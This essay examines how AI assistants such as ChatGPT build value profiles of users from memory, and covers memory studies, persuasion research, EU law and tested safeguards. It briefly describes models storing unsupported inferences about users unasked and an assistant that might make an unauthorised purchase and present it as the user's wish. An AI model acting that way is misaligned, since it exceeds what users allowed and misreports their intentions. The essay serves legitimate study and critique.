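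ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the entries without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some that people phrased differently. GPT-4o labelled 52 percent of the entries as having psychological content. Of these, 73 percent described a desire and 11 percent a belief. GPT-4o's labels mostly agreed with human checks. The entries were sentences, not value scores, but a system could easily build a value profile from them.

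One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user could have been making a playlist for someone else. When GPT-4o compared the entries ChatGPT had stored with what users had written, it rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see.

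Dash and colleagues conclude that most entries were faithful, partly because 84 percent overlapped directly with users' own words. But a false entry such as "User likes Nirvana" can overlap too, because it takes its most important word from the user's request. Other entries recorded a constraint along with the behaviour. In one, a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they lacked money and had limited access to doctors. If a later summary left out the reason, the user would seem to prefer a chatbot to a doctor.

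OpenAI has since changed the system, starting on 4 June 2026 according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that now combines information from many conversations and keeps it up to date, so a planned trip to Singapore later becomes a past one. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the score for accuracy over time rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent in 2026. These tests covered facts, preferences and dates, not inferences about what people value. Combining many conversations could correct a hasty inference drawn from one of them, or it could make that inference part of a general description of the person. The figures from the 2026 conference paper describe the older system, so they can't show which happens more often.

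### Harm from a wrong profile

The most direct harm is poor advice. Mara emphasises tradition when she talks to her mother. An assistant that learned about her only from those conversations might present moving home as a daughter's duty, an argument she gives little weight. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite a study of a related failure, in which models recommended neighbourhoods and colleges. The recommendations were a poorer match for Black users than for white users when compared with where people actually lived and studied.

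A wrong profile can also create evidence for itself. Suppose an assistant wrongly infers that Mara values power, so eight of every ten jobs it shows her are management posts. If she opened the advertisements at random, about 80 percent of her clicks would be on management posts, which would seem to confirm the inference. Over time she would see fewer jobs like the one at the community centre, and she might never know why.

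Some experimental evidence supports this worry. *Synthetic Personalities* cites a finding that models' biases grew as researchers added more material written by language models to the descriptions of simulated people. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 some survey-based statements of a person's values as a "memory", alongside the demographic details, its answers were closer to the group's in 93.3 percent of cases, compared with 81.4 percent without it. Neither experiment followed real users over time. Dash has also warned that chatbots could reinforce people's beliefs and increase political polarisation, but the memory study did not test this, as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) points out.

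People may also come to believe a false description of themselves, as the man who had never mentioned national security seemed to do after reading the model's explanation. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) describes an experiment in which Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality assessment. Each student thought it was written for them individually, and on average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. A user's agreement with a profile is therefore weak evidence that the profile is accurate.

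### Harm from an accurate profile

An accurate profile poses a different danger, because anyone who wants to influence the person it describes could use it. Experiments that tried to persuade people with messages matched to their profiles have had mixed results.

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues showed advertisements to more than 3.5 million Facebook users. Advertisements that matched people's extraversion or openness got up to 40 percent more clicks and 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or general ones. Critics replied that Facebook's software had chosen which users saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages that matched people's personality,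 political ideology or moral concerns. Across studies with 1,788 people, these messages were more persuasive than non-personalised ones. The messages matched to moral concerns come closest to value matching.

*Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no such advantage. GPT-4 wrote political messages for 8,587 people, tailoring some to the reader's demographic and political details. The messages changed people's minds, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive overall than the others. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 77,000 people, found that personalisation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point. Training and instructing models to be persuasive made a larger difference.

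In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a person.

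None of these five studies used Schwartz profiles, so the effect of knowing someone's ten value scores remains uncertain. It is probably modest for a single message and may be larger when a model can adjust its arguments during a conversation. A profile could also reveal weaknesses. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) warns that models can predict from dialogue and demographic details how susceptible someone is to particular biases, although it calls its results preliminary and mixed.

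An accurate profile can also expose people. In the ChatGPT study, 54 percent of participants had entries with data the researchers classed as especially sensitive, most often about health. A hostile government might infer someone's religion from a value profile, and an employer might infer a critical attitude to authority. An employer who preferred obedient staff could reject applicants with low conformity scores, and more accurate scores would make this discrimination more effective.

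### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to special categories of data, including data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. Organisations may process such data only under an exception, such as the person's explicit consent. Basic values are not among these categories, so a score for stimulation is ordinary personal data. But a high score for tradition might reveal a person's religion, especially when combined with a note about fasting.

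The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted special-category data broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required some people to submit declarations of their private interests, which an ethics commission published online. The court held that publishing the name of a spouse or partner from these declarations counts as processing special-category data, because the name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a system that infers a user's religion from requests for recipes and travel advice is processing special-category data even if the user never mentions religion.

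The prohibition can also cover wrong inferences. In a 2023 judgment about Meta (case C-252/21), the court stated that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. The court does not appear to have ruled on a value profile, so it remains unclear how strongly a score must point to a belief before the extra protection applies.

People also have a right to a copy of their personal data, which is how participants obtained their ChatGPT histories. They can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data supplemented, though these rights are harder to apply to an estimate than to a wrong address. If a company has recorded that Mara probably values tradition and she disputes it, the company could reply that the record accurately shows what its model calculated. She could at least ask it to add her own account. When processing depends on consent, people can withdraw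 it at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. The Act prohibits using AI to infer political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but that ban doesn't cover inferring them from the content of Mara's messages.

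The AI Act also lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and trying to influence how people vote, and sets stricter requirements for them. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest. A general assistant that uses a value profile to give career advice would usually fall outside the list, so the GDPR protects its users more than the Act does.

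### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Researchers and companies have tested parts of several safeguards, though seldom on whether they correct a real person's value profile.

| Safeguard | What the test involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | Koo and colleagues told a model not to treat silence as rejection of a value | The number of lowest ratings fell by more than half |
| Showing evidence | Yun and colleagues showed 20 people the model's reasoning | People could find errors, but the reasoning also won some over |
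| Asking the person | Liscio and colleagues used existing labels in place of people's replies | Not substantially better than standard methods |
| Updating old information | OpenAI tested answers that depend on the passage of time | 75.1% accuracy, up from 52.2% |
| Correction | Neplenbroek and colleagues changed models' activations to match the identity a user had stated | It worked for stated identities, but not for restoring "unknown" |
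| Revocable consent | No test of its effect on value profiles found | Unknown |

Abstaining is the best remedy for missing evidence, but models can't be relied on to abstain unprompted. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models systematically fail to tell whether a user's stated preferences determine an action. An assistant built on such a model could buy something the user never authorised and present the purchase as what they wanted. Developers could therefore enforce abstention outside the model, for example by leaving a value's score blank until there is evidence from at least three separate conversations.

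It is also better for a system to show the user's original message as evidence than to show the model's argument. Someone who sees "bands like Nirvana" next to "User likes Nirvana" can immediately spot the unsupported inference. The system should also ask for the person's own view before revealing its estimate. Asking is the only one of these safeguards that directly addresses constraint, but frequent questions would be tiresome, so an assistant should ask only when the answer would change its advice.

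Expiry dates would suit circumstances better than values. One option is to reduce the weight of old evidence gradually:

weight = 0.5^(age of the evidence ÷ half-life)

With a half-life of one year, a remark from two years ago would count a quarter as much as one from today. That rate might be right for a comment about money worries but too fast for a lifelong commitment to honesty, since adults' values usually change slowly. Researchers would have to measure suitable half-lives, which may differ between people.

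It is hard to fully correct what a system has inferred about a person. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can edit a summary of what the assistant remembers, but the summary leaves some things out, and the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" does not delete the information. To remove a saved memory fully, a user has to delete it, the chat it came from and any other copies. Withdrawing consent does little if the system can infer the same thing again from an old conversation.

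Another approach keeps personal information out of the profile. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewords requests before the user sends them. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test with about 36 requests, GPT-4o rated at least 94 percent of the new versions as revealing less about the user, and human reviewers found about nine in ten still as useful. The tool would have kept the Nirvana entry out of the user's profile, but it would also withhold facts that improve advice, such as Mara's need to support her parent.
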